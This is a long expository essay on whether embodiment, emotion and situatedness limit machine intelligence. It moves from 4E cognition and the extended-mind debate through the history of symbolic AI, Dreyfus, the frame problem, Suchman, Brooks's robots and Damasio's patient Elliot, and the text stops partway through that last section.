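# Embodiment, emotion and situatedness as limits on machine intelligence

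## What the claim says and what would count as a limit

Embodied cognition is the view that thinking depends on the body that perceives, acts and must stay alive, and not on the brain alone. Situated cognition is the view that thinking depends on its physical and social setting. Both gained support from the 1980s in opposition to the standard account of the time, which held that the brain is a computer and thinking is what it computes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* describes embodied cognition as a research programme with hardly any shared doctrine beyond the belief that this account neglects the body.

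Psychologists and philosophers developed these ideas to explain people and animals, and critics of artificial intelligence (AI) then applied them to machines. They argue that if human thinking needs a body, emotions and a setting, a machine that lacks them must fall short. Some conclude that such a machine could not think at all. Others, including the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, doubt that the usual idea of superintelligence makes sense. Because critics differ on how far and in what respect the machine falls short, an observation that refutes one version of the argument may not refute another.

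### A nurse's worry

A nurse on a surgical ward checks a man who had an operation the day before. His pulse, blood pressure and breathing rate are all normal, but she thinks he looks wrong and asks a doctor to come. Under some hospital warning systems, a nurse's worry is enough reason to call for help, even when every measurement is normal.

*When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) analyses 22 articles on this kind of judgement, and its account suggests roughly what body, emotion and setting each contribute. The nurse senses the patient's condition through her body, by feeling for a pulse, listening to his breathing and noticing a look in his eyes. Her worry, which goes with a sense of responsibility for him, brings her back to the bedside sooner and prompts her to call for help, though fear of making a wrong decision can keep her quiet. The setting lets her compare him with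 how he usually is. A sombre patient is unremarkable unless she knows that he is usually boisterous, and the review *What factors influence ward nurses' recognition of and response to patient deterioration?* lists not knowing the patient among the barriers to noticing a decline. The setting also includes the colleague who confirms her impression, and a ward culture in which speaking up is either safe or risky.

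Such judgements are often right. The systematic review *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* found that nurses frequently describe worry before the vital signs change, but its evidence came from retrospective studies, which hindsight may have biased. *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019) recorded the judgements as nurses made them. Nurses on four hospital units rated each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of every shift and again whenever their view changed. Over 31,159 patient-shifts they flagged 492 possible deteriorations, and reviewers who did not know the ratings confirmed 380 of them, or 77%. The ordinary risk of a transfer to intensive care was 0.15% per patient-day. The risk was 2.6% for patients rated 3 or 4, and 5.8% for those rated 4. Reviewers confirmed 68% of the alarms from nurses in their first year and 79%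 of those from more experienced nurses.

The study could not separate intuition from deliberate analysis, since nurses also take vital signs into account. The transfer figures are also partly circular. Nurses called a doctor or other clinician in 98% of cases where they rated a patient 4, and the call may have helped cause the transfer that then counted as a correct prediction.

A computer program can make part of the same judgement. CONCERN, a warning system described in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, converts the timing and frequency of nurses' checks into an hourly risk score for each patient. The program cannot touch a patient or feel worry, but it uses the records that worried nurses leave, and Sarah Rossetti, first author of the system's trial, says it would not work without the nurses. Whether CONCERN counts for or against the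 need for a body depends on whether the body has to be the machine's own.

### Terms

Much of the literature on body and setting is known as 4E cognition, short for embodied, embedded, extended and enacted. *4E Cognition* (Newen and Gallagher, 2026) defines each term.

A mental ability is weakly embodied if it consists partly of activity in brain areas that ordinarily handle sensing and movement. It is strongly embodied if it consists partly of things outside the brain, such as anatomy, posture, movement or the workings of the gut. A nurse's judgement, for example, is weakly embodied if activity in the touch areas of her brain is part of it, and strongly embodied if her fingertips and quickening heart are part of it. This difference matters for machines because weak embodiment requires only a certain kind of internal state, which a computer might have without limbs.

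An ability is embedded if it depends causally on things outside the agent, and extended if those things are part of the ability. When a nurse uses a patient's chart to recall yesterday's readings, the chart is an aid to her memory on the embedded view and part of her memory on the extended view. Situated cognition covers both claims.

An ability is enacted if it consists partly of the agent's capacities for action. Newen and Gallagher give the example of a blind person wearing a device that turned images from a head-mounted camera into patterns of touch on the skin or tongue. After some hours of practice, the wearer could recognise the shapes of a table and chairs. The device worked only if the wearer controlled the camera's movements, which suggests that this kind of perceiving involves knowing how the input changes as one moves.

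Grounding is the link between a symbol or internal state and the thing in the world it stands for. *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2022), a report on a Santa Fe Institute workshop, illustrates it with two species of frog that have similar neural circuits. The circuit responds to flies in one species and to ants in the other, so the same signal means "fly" in one frog and "ant" in the other, and examining the circuit alone would not show which. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols inside a mind or a program come to refer to anything. Critics of AI raise it about programs that, for example, process the word "pulse" but have never had any contact with a pulse.

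An emotion is a state that changes attention, valuation and action. A feeling is the conscious experience of that state. The neurologist Antonio Damasio's argument that good decisions need emotion is about people, whereas a machine could easily have an emotion without the feeling. Newen and Gallagher ask whether Sophia, a talking robot, could fear an aggressive dog, and they list seven features that characterise an emotion. The robot could have four of them: a disposition to flee or freeze, a frightened face, the assessment that the dog is dangerous, and an actual dog for the fear to be about. It would lack bodily arousal and conscious experience. They find the seventh feature, the way norms and company change fear, hard to apply to a robot at all. They suggest that if this counts as fear, it is a new type that is neither bodily nor conscious. A critic who says "machines have no emotions"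 may therefore mean that they lack the disposition, the arousal or the experience, and should say which.

Optimisation means changing a system so that it scores higher on a stated measure, which engineers call the objective. A hospital could optimise a program to predict transfers to intensive care within 24 hours, and the program's score might keep rising without any patient faring better. Superintelligence is a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all fields of interest. This definition concerns only performance, so the system could be made of anything and need not think the way people do.

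### Causes and parts

Everyone agrees that thinking depends causally on the body, since a person deprived of oxygen soon stops thinking. The dispute is over whether the dependence is also constitutive, meaning that the body is part of what thinking is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a scone. Baking powder and a hot oven both make it rise, but only the baking powder is in the scone. Newen and Gallagher use the example of a car, which needs fuel to run but needs a motor to be a car at all. On the strict definition they give, a feature is constitutive of a process only if the process could not occur without it in any possible world.

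An older entry under the same title, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied cognition* (2011), defines cognition as embodied when the body beyond the brain plays a significant causal or constitutive role in it. This broad definition makes it easy to find evidence that the body influences thinking, call thinking embodied, and then draw conclusions that would follow only if the body were part of thinking.

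The best-known argument for constitutive dependence comes from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and looks them up as other people consult their memory. If the entry for a museum guides Otto there just as a memory would, they argued, then the entry is part of his mind. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa reply with a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. The error they see, the "coupling-constitution fallacy", is concluding that one thing is part of another because the two interact closely. For example, nerve cells release a chemical that makes a muscle contract, but the release is not part of the contraction.

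Adams and Aizawa say that we can show something is part of thinking only by examining its own nature, which requires a theory of what makes a process cognitive. They propose that cognition consists of certain causal processes involving states that have meaning in their own right, unlike ink in a notebook, which has meaning only by convention. They admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive.

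Defenders of the extended view reply that they don't count every interaction with an object as part of thinking. The words on a page count because the writer reads them and goes on from there, but the scratch of the pencil doesn't, because it contributes nothing to the writing. They add that the page can be part of a thinking system even though no thinking happens in the page itself, just as none happens in a single neuron. The philosopher Robert Rupert considers the extended view unnecessary because the embedded view already explains why Otto does better with a notebook. In his view, using a tool doesn't make it part of the user, any more than an axe becomes part of the person who swings it. Newen and Gallagher expect no resolution until the parties agree on some of the central concepts.

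Aizawa has used the same distinction to question the body's role in thinking. At the Santa Fe workshop he described patients under drugs that block the signals from nerve to muscle, who cannot move but stay conscious, with their thinking largely intact. Another participant mentioned people with locked-in syndrome who have written books by blinking. These cases count against the view that thinking consists of movement or of constant exchange with the surroundings. They are weaker evidence against other views of the body's role, since the patients still have a heartbeat and hormones, and they learned to think in bodies that moved. The philosopher Lisa Miracchi objected that what the patients' thoughts are about may still depend on the world outside them.

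If a body is part of what thinking is, a machine without one does not think, whatever it can do. But if a body is only a cause of thinking, something else may also produce it, as another source of heat would bake the scone. Even constitutive dependence may not require a biological body. Clark defends counting the notebook as part of the mind because of its role, whatever it is made of. By that reasoning, an artificial body, or a program that did a body's job, ought to work for a machine too. Opponents of the extended mind, however, are not necessarily optimistic about AI. When someone at the workshop asked Aizawa about GPT-3, a neural network trained to predict text, he replied that many modern AI systems may be using the wrong algorithms.

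### Four claims about machines

People who say that a machine needs a body, emotions or a setting may mean any of four things. Without the missing ingredient, machine intelligence is

- (a) impossible;
- (b) capped at some level;
- (c) possible, but slower or costlier to reach;
- (d) possible, but different in kind.

A critic can make different claims about different ingredients, for instance (a) about the setting and (c) about the body, but must also say what the machine is missing. As Millhouse and colleagues point out, every intelligent system exists in the physical world, so every one has a body and a setting in some minimal sense. Even a computer in a rack has a temperature and a power supply. The claims become testable once "body" is defined more specifically, for instance as limbs that the system can move or an internal state that it must regulate to survive.

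To refute (a), it is enough to find one system that lacks the ingredient but does what the critic said required it. The critic must name the task beforehand, though. If the critic answers every success by saying that it was not real thinking, (a) becomes true by definition, and no prediction about what machines will do follows from it.

Claim (b) must specify a level of performance and a way to measure it, and a machine that exceeds that level without the ingredient would refute the claim. Evidence for a cap is hard to get because scores also level off for ordinary reasons, such as the test having a maximum score or the useful data running out. A plateau would support the claim if it persisted through more data, more computing power and better training methods, and disappeared when the machine got a body.

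To test (c), an experimenter gives two systems the same objective but only one of them the ingredient, then measures the data, time and energy each uses to reach the same score. If the system without the ingredient needs no more than the other, (c) is false for that task. In a similar comparison by Martin and Schwartz, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, children were better at working out a quarter of eight when they could handle pie pieces than when they could only look at them. This is evidence that handling things helps, but not that a child who only looks can never learn fractions. The count should also include work that others do for the system, such as the examinations by nurses that allow CONCERN to do without hands.

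Claim (d) comes from the idea that the concepts a creature can acquire depend on its body, so creatures with different bodies would understand their surroundings differently. Vision shows how this works for perception. Newen and Gallagher note that the fields of a person's two eyes overlap by about 135 degrees and a horse's by only 65 to 80, but the horse sees almost all the way round. The person has good depth perception over a wider area, while the horse can spot a predator behind it, and it would be odd to rank one kind of vision above the other in general. A machine without the ingredient would count against (d) if it sorted unfamiliar things as people do and made the same mistakes. Equal test scores would not refute (d), since two systems can reach the same score in different ways.

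Only (a) and (b) rule out superintelligence, and (b) only if the cap is below the level in the definition. If (c) is true, superintelligence takes longer or costs more. Claim (d) allows for a machine that outperforms people in every field but understands very little the way they do.

All four leave open whether machines are conscious. A machine might feel nothing and still diagnose patients better than any doctor, or feel something and diagnose them badly. A critic who thinks that good judgement requires feeling links a machine's ability to its consciousness, but that further premise needs its own evidence. The nurses' ratings do not provide it, because they record how worried each nurse said she was, and nobody can tell from them whether the feeling of worry contributed to her judgement.

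## 1956 to 2000: symbolic programs, their critics, and robots without central models

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon helped make precise the view that the brain is a computer, and they tested it by writing programs. In 1956, they and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the logical foundations of mathematics. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1975) stated the principle they believed explained such results.

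### Symbols and search

A symbol, in their sense, is a physical pattern that can combine with others into an expression. A physical symbol system is a machine that holds a collection of expressions and has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. Some expressions designate processes, and the system can interpret these expressions by carrying out the processes, as a computer does when it runs a program.

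Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that any such system, if large enough, can be organised to show general intelligence. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. Newell and Simon used "general intelligent action" to mean behaviour of human scope, which suits the system's ends and adapts to its surroundings in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity.

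The physical symbol system hypothesis does not mention a body. Designation links an expression to an object, but in the early programs that object was usually another expression. Newell and Simon recalled that colleagues asked which list in these programs finally held the data, and found it strange that the symbols stood only for other symbol structures.

Newell and Simon compared the hypothesis to the germ theory of disease and said it could be false. Their evidence for sufficiency was the growing range of tasks that programs could do. Their evidence for necessity came from psychology, where researchers recorded people thinking aloud and wrote programs to reproduce the steps. They also cited the lack of any equally specific rival, which is weaker evidence because a rival might not have been invented yet.

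Their General Problem Solver (GPS), also written with Shaw, shows how a planning program of the time worked. The programmer described a starting situation, a goal and a set of operators, the permitted ways of changing the situation. GPS compared the situation with the goal, picked out a difference and selected an operator that reduces that kind of difference. If the operator could not yet be applied, GPS made its missing conditions a new goal and repeated the process. Suppose a child is at home and should be at school. The difference is location, which driving can change. But the car won't start because its battery is flat, so replacing the battery becomes the next goal.

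Such shortcuts matter because trying every option soon becomes impossible. If every chess position allowed 30 moves, there would be 810,000 ways to play the next four moves and 729 million ways to play the next six. Newell and Simon therefore added a second hypothesis, that symbol systems solve problems by heuristic search, generating and modifying candidate solutions until one passes a test and using rules of thumb to reach promising candidates early.

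### Dreyfus and the sense of what matters

In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus learned of these claims through his brother Stuart, who worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired Hubert to evaluate Newell and Simon's work.

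Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, found a pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulty. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had lost its last official game, in 1960, to a ten-year-old novice. One reviewer had praised a geometry program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Pappus had published it in about 300 AD. Government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation over ten years, and leading researchers now doubted that fully automatic, high-quality translation was possible.

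Dreyfus thought that these failures had a common source, which he illustrated with a chess player's spoken commentary. The player first notices that his opponent's rook is undefended, then works through the consequences of possible moves. Dreyfus called the second step "counting out" and agreed that a computer could do it. But the player had "zeroed in" on the rook without checking every piece in turn, guided by cues from the whole board that he was only dimly aware of. Simon explained this as an unconscious search using good rules of thumb. Dreyfus asked why, if the unconscious search works so well, the player switches to a slow and clumsy conscious one after finding the rook.

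Dreyfus made a similar point about GPS. One version planned its logic proofs by first solving a simplified problem. The programmers had classed eight of its twelve rules for rewriting expressions as essential, such as turning "P or P" into "P", and four as inessential, such as turning "P or Q" into "Q or P". The program found a route using only the essential rules and then filled in the details. He observed that the insight lay in sorting the rules, which people had done before the program ran. A second program could sort the rules only if it had some way to identify the essential ones, which might require a third program, and so on.

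Outside formal games the difficulty gets worse, because nobody can list in advance what might matter. A person betting on a horse usually considers its age, its jockey and its past races. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner, and occasionally such a fact decides the race. A program could never finish examining every possibly relevant fact, but if it excluded most of them, it would sometimes miss the decisive one. Dreyfus argued that people avoid this problem because they have needs. A need often begins as a vague sense that something is wrong and becomes definite only when some action relieves it, so a programmer cannot state it clearly as a goal at the start. On this view, skilled action depends on a sense of what matters that no set of rules can replace.

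From this he derived forecasts for four kinds of task:

| Kind of task | Examples | Forecast for digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Rote association | Memorising nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Programmable |
| Non-formal | Riddles, translating ordinary language, recognising varied and distorted patterns | Out of reach |
| Simple formal | Noughts and crosses, draughts, reading a typed page | Programmable |
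| Complex formal | Chess, go, difficult mathematical proofs | Programmable to a small extent |

For the non-formal tasks, Dreyfus was making claim (a), that machine intelligence is impossible without the missing ingredient. He named the tasks beforehand, as a critic should. But he limited the claim to digital computers. He wrote that progress on these tasks would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, of which the human brain was the only existing example.

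Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), replied angrily in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus had most of his facts wrong. He also accused Dreyfus of concluding that no algorithm could exist because he could not imagine one. This second objection has some merit. Dreyfus had good reasons for thinking that explicit lists of facts and rules would fail, but a digital computer can also store what it has learnt in other forms. People do not entirely escape the horse-race problem either, since most of them would also miss the goldenrod.

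Dreyfus's 1965 report had little about the body, but his 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*, had a chapter on it. There he complained that AI researchers, like philosophers from Plato to Descartes, treated the body as an obstacle to reason. He argued that having a body gives people loose, adjustable expectations about a whole situation, and that these expectations determine what the details mean. A person can also transfer a skill from one part of the body to another without relearning it, for example by writing in the sand with a foot.

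The sociologist Harry Collins accepted many of Dreyfus's arguments but not his conclusion about individual machines. In *Embedded or embodied?*, a review of a later edition of Dreyfus's book, he argued that Dreyfus had wrongly attributed a group's characteristics to each of its members. A community may need bodies to develop its language, but a member with very little use of her body might still learn it from the others. Collins's example was Madeleine, a blind patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who had never used her hands but had become well read because others read to her. Dreyfus answered that Madeleine still had a body that moved and had a front and a back. If such a body is enough, thinking requires much less than the skilled, active body described in his book.

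### The frame problem

Researchers who wanted programs to reason in formal logic also had trouble specifying what was relevant. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes pointed out that such a program needs statements about what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged. For example, the program cannot deduce that a person still has a telephone after looking up a number unless someone has written down that looking up a number doesn't change this. They called this the frame problem.

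A robot in a hospital room might have a program that keeps track of five facts: where the trolley is, where the cup is, whether the door is open, whether the lamp is on and what colour the wall is. If the robot has five actions and each changes one fact, five statements cover the changes. But each action leaves four facts unchanged, so the program needs another twenty statements, such as "moving the trolley does not open the door". With 100 facts and 100 actions, it needs 100 statements about what changes and 9,900 about what stays the same. To predict the state of the room after a ten-step plan, the program must apply 99 statements about what stays the same at each step, or 990 in all, to establish that nothing else has changed.

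In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson avoided the long list in STRIPS, a planner they wrote for the robot Shakey at the Stanford Research Institute. They gave each action a list of the facts it makes true and a list of those it makes false, and the program treated everything else as unchanged. In the hospital room, that removes all 9,900 statements. But if the cup is on the trolley, moving the trolley also moves the cup, and the program will have the cup in the wrong place. The designer can add a rule that things on a trolley move with it, but the rule will need exceptions, such as for a cup that slides off when the trolley hits the door frame.

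Logicians made good progress on the narrow problem of writing all this down briefly. In 1991 Raymond Reiter showed that, under certain conditions, one statement per fact is enough, provided it covers every way the fact can change. Daniel Dennett had argued in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) that a wider problem would remain. He imagined a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its actions. When the bomb explodes, this robot has just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot sorts the implications into relevant and irrelevant ones, and is still setting aside thousands of irrelevant ones when its time runs out.

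The frame problem is a version of the problem in Dreyfus's horse race example. It shows that an intelligent system needs some quick way of limiting what it considers. Dreyfus thought that bodily skills and needs do this for people, but the frame problem alone gives no reason to think that only they can.

### Emotion as an interrupt

Knowing what matters includes knowing when to drop everything else, and Simon had already proposed that emotion serves this function. The psychologist Ulric Neisser had complained in 1963 that computer programs, unlike people, did not grow up, had no emotions and pursued a single goal. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) accepted this as a fair description of existing programs and tried to address the points about emotion and single goals. He was writing about people, but he treated them as information processors of a kind that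 one could also program.

Simon assumed a serial processor, which can do only a few things at a time. It works through a hierarchy of goals, in which walking to an address consists of walking along blocks and crossing streets, and walking along a block consists of taking steps. It stops pursuing a goal when it has reached it, the result is good enough, time is up or every method has failed. It can serve several needs by queuing them, as long as each need arises early enough. Hunger, for instance, has to begin well before starvation to leave time for finding food.

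A queue fails when something cannot wait. A person who smells smoke while writing a letter, for example, should not finish the letter first. Simon therefore added a process that monitors for urgent needs more or less continuously and can suspend any other activity. He proposed that this interrupt mechanism is emotion, and he listed three kinds of trigger: sudden events in the surroundings, bodily needs such as thirst, and thoughts or memories that arouse anxiety.

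Simon's theory explains why a learner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to watch the road, while a practised cyclist can do both at once. The practised cyclist is also calmer, because fewer things need to interrupt. The theory also explains why other people arouse strong emotion, since they are the least predictable part of anyone's surroundings. A salesman finds customers less stressful as he gains experience and learns to predict them. Simon thought emotion was usually helpful but became harmful when its trigger was so persistent that it kept interrupting the person's response to it.

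In Simon's theory, the body has a secondary role. An interruption replaces the current goals in the central nervous system. It may also quicken the heart and cause other bodily arousal, which Simon assumed a person then feels. He cited evidence that animals still behaved emotionally after surgeons had cut most of the connections that carry this arousal, which suggests that the arousal is an effect of the interruption, not its cause. But the evidence did not show whether the animals made decisions as well as before. Simon said little about feelings, and he conceded that the theory probably did not explain the emotion of someone listening to music.

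Sloman and Croucher (1981) extended this idea in *Why robots will have emotions*. They argued that emotions result from interactions among motives, beliefs and perceptions, as when fulfilling or frustrating one motive disturbs the processes that serve another, and that understanding emotions requires studying the architecture of the whole mind. Sloman (1990) summarised the argument in *Emotions*, a message to an online discussion group. On this account, an intelligent agent needs certain mechanisms to cope with limited resources, many changing motives and a world it cannot fully predict. Those mechanisms can also generate emotional states, so designers don't have to add emotion as a separate part.

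Sloman separated this from feeling an emotion, which he thought requires further mechanisms for self-monitoring. In his view, a robot would need a body like ours, or a simulation of one, to have the full range of human emotions, including nausea and being startled. But an almost disembodied intelligence could be excited at the prospect of a mathematical discovery and disappointed when it failed. He thought the symbol grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad named the same year, was largely a red herring.

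If Sloman is right, a machine without emotions may lack something important, namely the machinery for managing competing goals, which produces emotions as a side effect. The argument rested on reasoning about design, without experimental support. Ten years after the first paper, in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) were still describing a setting in which someone could build an agent with some of these features. They thought that existing theories needed extending.

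### Plans and a photocopier

Simon's processor abandons its plan in an emergency but otherwise acts by carrying it out. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, doubted that people act this way even when nothing goes wrong. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) she examined how people used a large photocopier with a computerised help system that displayed instructions for each job.

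Suchman filmed first-time users working in pairs, so that they would explain to each other what they were doing. She then arranged the record in four columns. The first held what the users said and did that the machine could not detect, and the second the actions it could detect. The third held what the machine displayed, and the fourth the designers' reason for displaying it. Most of what happened was in the first column. The machine could register events such as someone pressing a button or closing a cover, but it could not detect the users' conversation, where they were looking or their puzzlement.

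The help system made up for this with a plan. At the start it asked what kind of copies the users wanted, selected a procedure and then treated each event it detected as a step in that procedure. This worked as long as the users did what the designers had expected. Suchman described two ways it failed. In a "false alarm", the users thought they had made a mistake when they had not. For example, a repeated instruction could mean "do the same with the next page" or "that did not work, try again", and between people it often means the latter. In a "garden path", the users made a mistake that produced an event fitting the procedure. The machine went on to the next instruction, so the users assumed all was well and discovered the trouble only later, when its cause was hard to find.

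Suchman concluded that a plan is a resource for action and does not determine it in any strong sense. Someone about to take a canoe through rapids may plan to keep left and pass between two rocks. The plan puts her in a good position, but once she is in the rapids she responds to the current with whatever skill she has. Afterwards, people also describe their actions as following a plan, which makes plans look more important than they were.

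Suchman's filmed sessions show, move by move, how a breakdown came about, which a count of errors would not. With only a handful of sessions and one machine, they cannot show how often such breakdowns happen. To address the problem, she suggested giving machines more access to what users do, making the limits of that access clear to users, and finding ways to compensate for what remained hidden. Her evidence therefore supports the idea that a machine needs access to the setting to work with people, but it does not show whether the machine needs a body beyond the necessary sensors.

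### From Moravec's paradox to Brooks's robots

Engineers who built robots with sensors and wheels found that perception and movement, supposedly the simple part, were hard. At Stanford, Hans Moravec worked on a cart that steered by television camera. In 1979 it crossed a room full of chairs without help in about five hours. It stopped after every metre or so for ten to fifteen minutes while the computer processed the images and planned the next move.

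In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this contrast, now known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Over hundreds of millions of years, natural selection has given animals large and efficient brain systems for sensing and moving, so these abilities can seem effortless even though they need an enormous amount of computation. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it difficult because they are not very good at it.

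Moravec did not think this set a limit on machines. He estimated how much computation the brain does by comparing the retina with programs that did a similar job, and he expected computers to catch up within decades. His paradox is therefore a version of claim (c), that some abilities are much harder to achieve than they appear.

Robots such as Shakey repeatedly sensed the room, updated a central model of it, used the model to make a plan and then acted. Rodney Brooks, who built robots at MIT, thought the central model was the mistake. From 1986 he developed the subsumption architecture, in which each layer of control connects sensors directly to motors and produces a complete behaviour of its own. The builder tests one layer until it works, then adds another on top. A higher layer can replace some of the signals in a lower one, but the lower layer keeps running.

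His first such robot, Allen, had a ring of twelve sonar sensors and three layers:

1. The lowest layer avoided collisions. It treated every nearby object as if it were pushing the robot away, added up the pushes and moved the robot in the resulting direction. It also stopped the robot if something was straight ahead. With this layer alone, Allen would sit in the middle of a room until someone approached, and then retreat.
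2. The second layer made the robot wander. About every ten seconds it chose a random direction, which it combined with the pushes from nearby objects, so that Allen wandered about without hitting anything.
3. The third layer made it explore. It picked out a distant place and steered towards it, overriding the random direction. Because avoiding obstacles kept taking the robot off course, this layer used the turning of the wheels to measure how far it had come and corrected the heading.

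Allen had no map of the room and no description of obstacles. Brooks's student Jonathan Connell later built Herbert, a robot that collected empty drinks cans from offices and whose parts coordinated through the outside world. The arm began to reach when the wheels stopped turning, without any message from the part that drove Herbert up to the can, and the hand closed when something came between its fingers. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, because it is always up to date and a robot only has to look at it.

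Brooks believed this approach could lead by stages to human-level intelligence, because moving and sensing had taken most of evolutionary time to develop and reasoning had followed quickly. Allen and Herbert are good evidence that a machine can act sensibly in a cluttered room without the central model that Shakey's designers had taken for granted. They are much weaker evidence for the rest of the programme, because avoiding a chair and grasping a can both depend on things the robot can sense at the time.

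### Replies from Kirsh, Vera and Simon

David Kirsh made that objection in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991). He agreed that a surprising amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, provided a creature's senses respond to the right features of its surroundings. But he thought there was a limit to what a creature could do without concepts. He used "concept" to mean, roughly, something that lets a creature treat different appearances as the same thing and think about that thing when it is absent.

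Kirsh listed activities that seem to need this, such as taking precautions against a danger that is not yet in sight, predicting what another agent will do, following a new recipe or a piece of advice, and choosing the right sheet of paper to wrap a parcel. In each case, what the agent currently senses is not enough to determine what it should do. He argued that concepts can also make perception, learning and control much simpler, even where they are not strictly necessary. Kirsh thus turned claim (b) against Brooks, arguing that a machine with a body but no concepts would be limited. He did not show where the limit was, and a robot builder could reply that concepts might develop out of further layers. Maja Matarić, who worked with Brooks, built a robot called Toto that recorded landmarks and found its way back to them, using a map spread across many small behaviours. Toto is evidence for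 Brooks's architecture, but it also supports Kirsh's argument, since it needed some kind of map to do the task.

Alonso Vera and Simon answered both Suchman and Brooks in *Situated Action: A Symbolic Interpretation* (1993). They agreed that intelligent systems must respond quickly to a changing world, but denied that this was a problem for the symbolic approach. They argued that some symbolic programs already did this, and that the supposedly symbol-free robots used many symbols. When Allen's sonar detects an obstacle, an internal signal makes the robot turn. By Newell and Simon's definition, that signal designates the obstacle because it makes the robot's behaviour depend on the obstacle.

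The reply saves the hypothesis by weakening it. David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau, who worked on neural networks, objected that Vera and Simon had erased the distinction between a symbol and a signal. *Physical symbol system*, an encyclopedia article, reports their point that if the two are the same, sufficiency is "a given, unless one is a dualist". The hypothesis would then claim little more than that a digital machine can be intelligent. Newell and Simon's original requirements were much stronger. A symbol had to be able to stand for any expression whatever, and the system had to be able to create and modify expressions in arbitrary ways. Allen's sonar signals meet neither requirement. The robots therefore count against the strong hypothesis as an account of simple behaviour, but not as an account of general intelligence, which no robot had.

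### What had come true by 2000

Simon's prediction about chess came true thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, whereas Newell, Shaw and Simon had estimated that a human player considers fewer than 100 per move. Dreyfus had underestimated how well a machine could play by counting out, but this difference supports his view that people play in some other way. Deep Blue is a clear case of claim (d), in which a machine reaches the same level of performance by different means.

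The prediction about mathematics also came true about thirty years late, in 1996, when a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, which mathematicians had been unable to settle since the 1930s. It is less clear whether the prediction about music came true. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook an imitation of Bach by David Cope's program for the real thing, but this does not show that the program wrote music that critics value. Psychologists had written many of their theories, but not most, as programs.

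Dreyfus's forecast for non-formal tasks held up well against programs made of explicit rules. Translation software still produced rough and often comical results. Since 1984 Douglas Lenat's Cyc project had employed people to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, and after about a million entries it had nothing like a person's common sense. The forecast did worse as a claim about digital computers. Dreyfus and Dreyfus contrasted the symbolic school of AI with another that simulated networks of neurons and relied on learning and statistics. In 1998 Yann LeCun and colleagues described a network of this kind that was reading several million cheques a day. Dreyfus had listed recognising varied and distorted patterns among the tasks for which no program was possible, but this network did it on ordinary digital computers, without a body. It had learnt what matters in a handwritten 7 from examples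 that people had labelled, rather than from rules written by its designers.

Moravec's paradox still held in 2000, when no robot could perceive and move as well as a one-year-old. Brooks had been right that robots could do simple tasks without a central model, but his approach had made little progress towards human intelligence. Cog, the humanoid robot his group began in 1993, could turn towards a moving object and reach for it, but had none of a child's understanding. Meanwhile, planning had found uses where designers could describe the setting well. In 1999 NASA let a planning program control the spacecraft Deep Space 1 for a short trial. Robots that worked among people tended to combine the two approaches. Minerva, which guided visitors round a Smithsonian museum in 1998, planned its tours on a map it had learnt and used a much faster routine to avoid people who stepped in front of it.

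## From 1994: whether good decisions need emotion

Simon's theory of emotion as an interrupt left open whether someone who lost normal emotional responses would still make good decisions. Antonio Damasio, then at the University of Iowa, studied patients who seemed to have lost them. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he argued from their difficulties that reason depends on emotion and on signals from the body. If he is right about people, a machine that reasons without anything like emotion might make poor decisions however good its logic.

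### Patients who reasoned well and chose badly

*The Somatic Marker Hypotheses* (Colombetti, 2008) retells the history of Damasio's best-known patient, Elliot, called EVR in the medical reports. He was 35, married with two children, and the chief accountant of a building firm when doctors found a brain tumour. The operation removed both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes near the midline, above the eye sockets. He went back to work after three months, but soon ignored his relatives' warnings, put all his money into a partnership with a man the firm had fired, and went bankrupt. Later employers dismissed him for lateness and disorganisation. His wife left him, and a month after the divorce he married again, also against advice. That marriage lasted two years.

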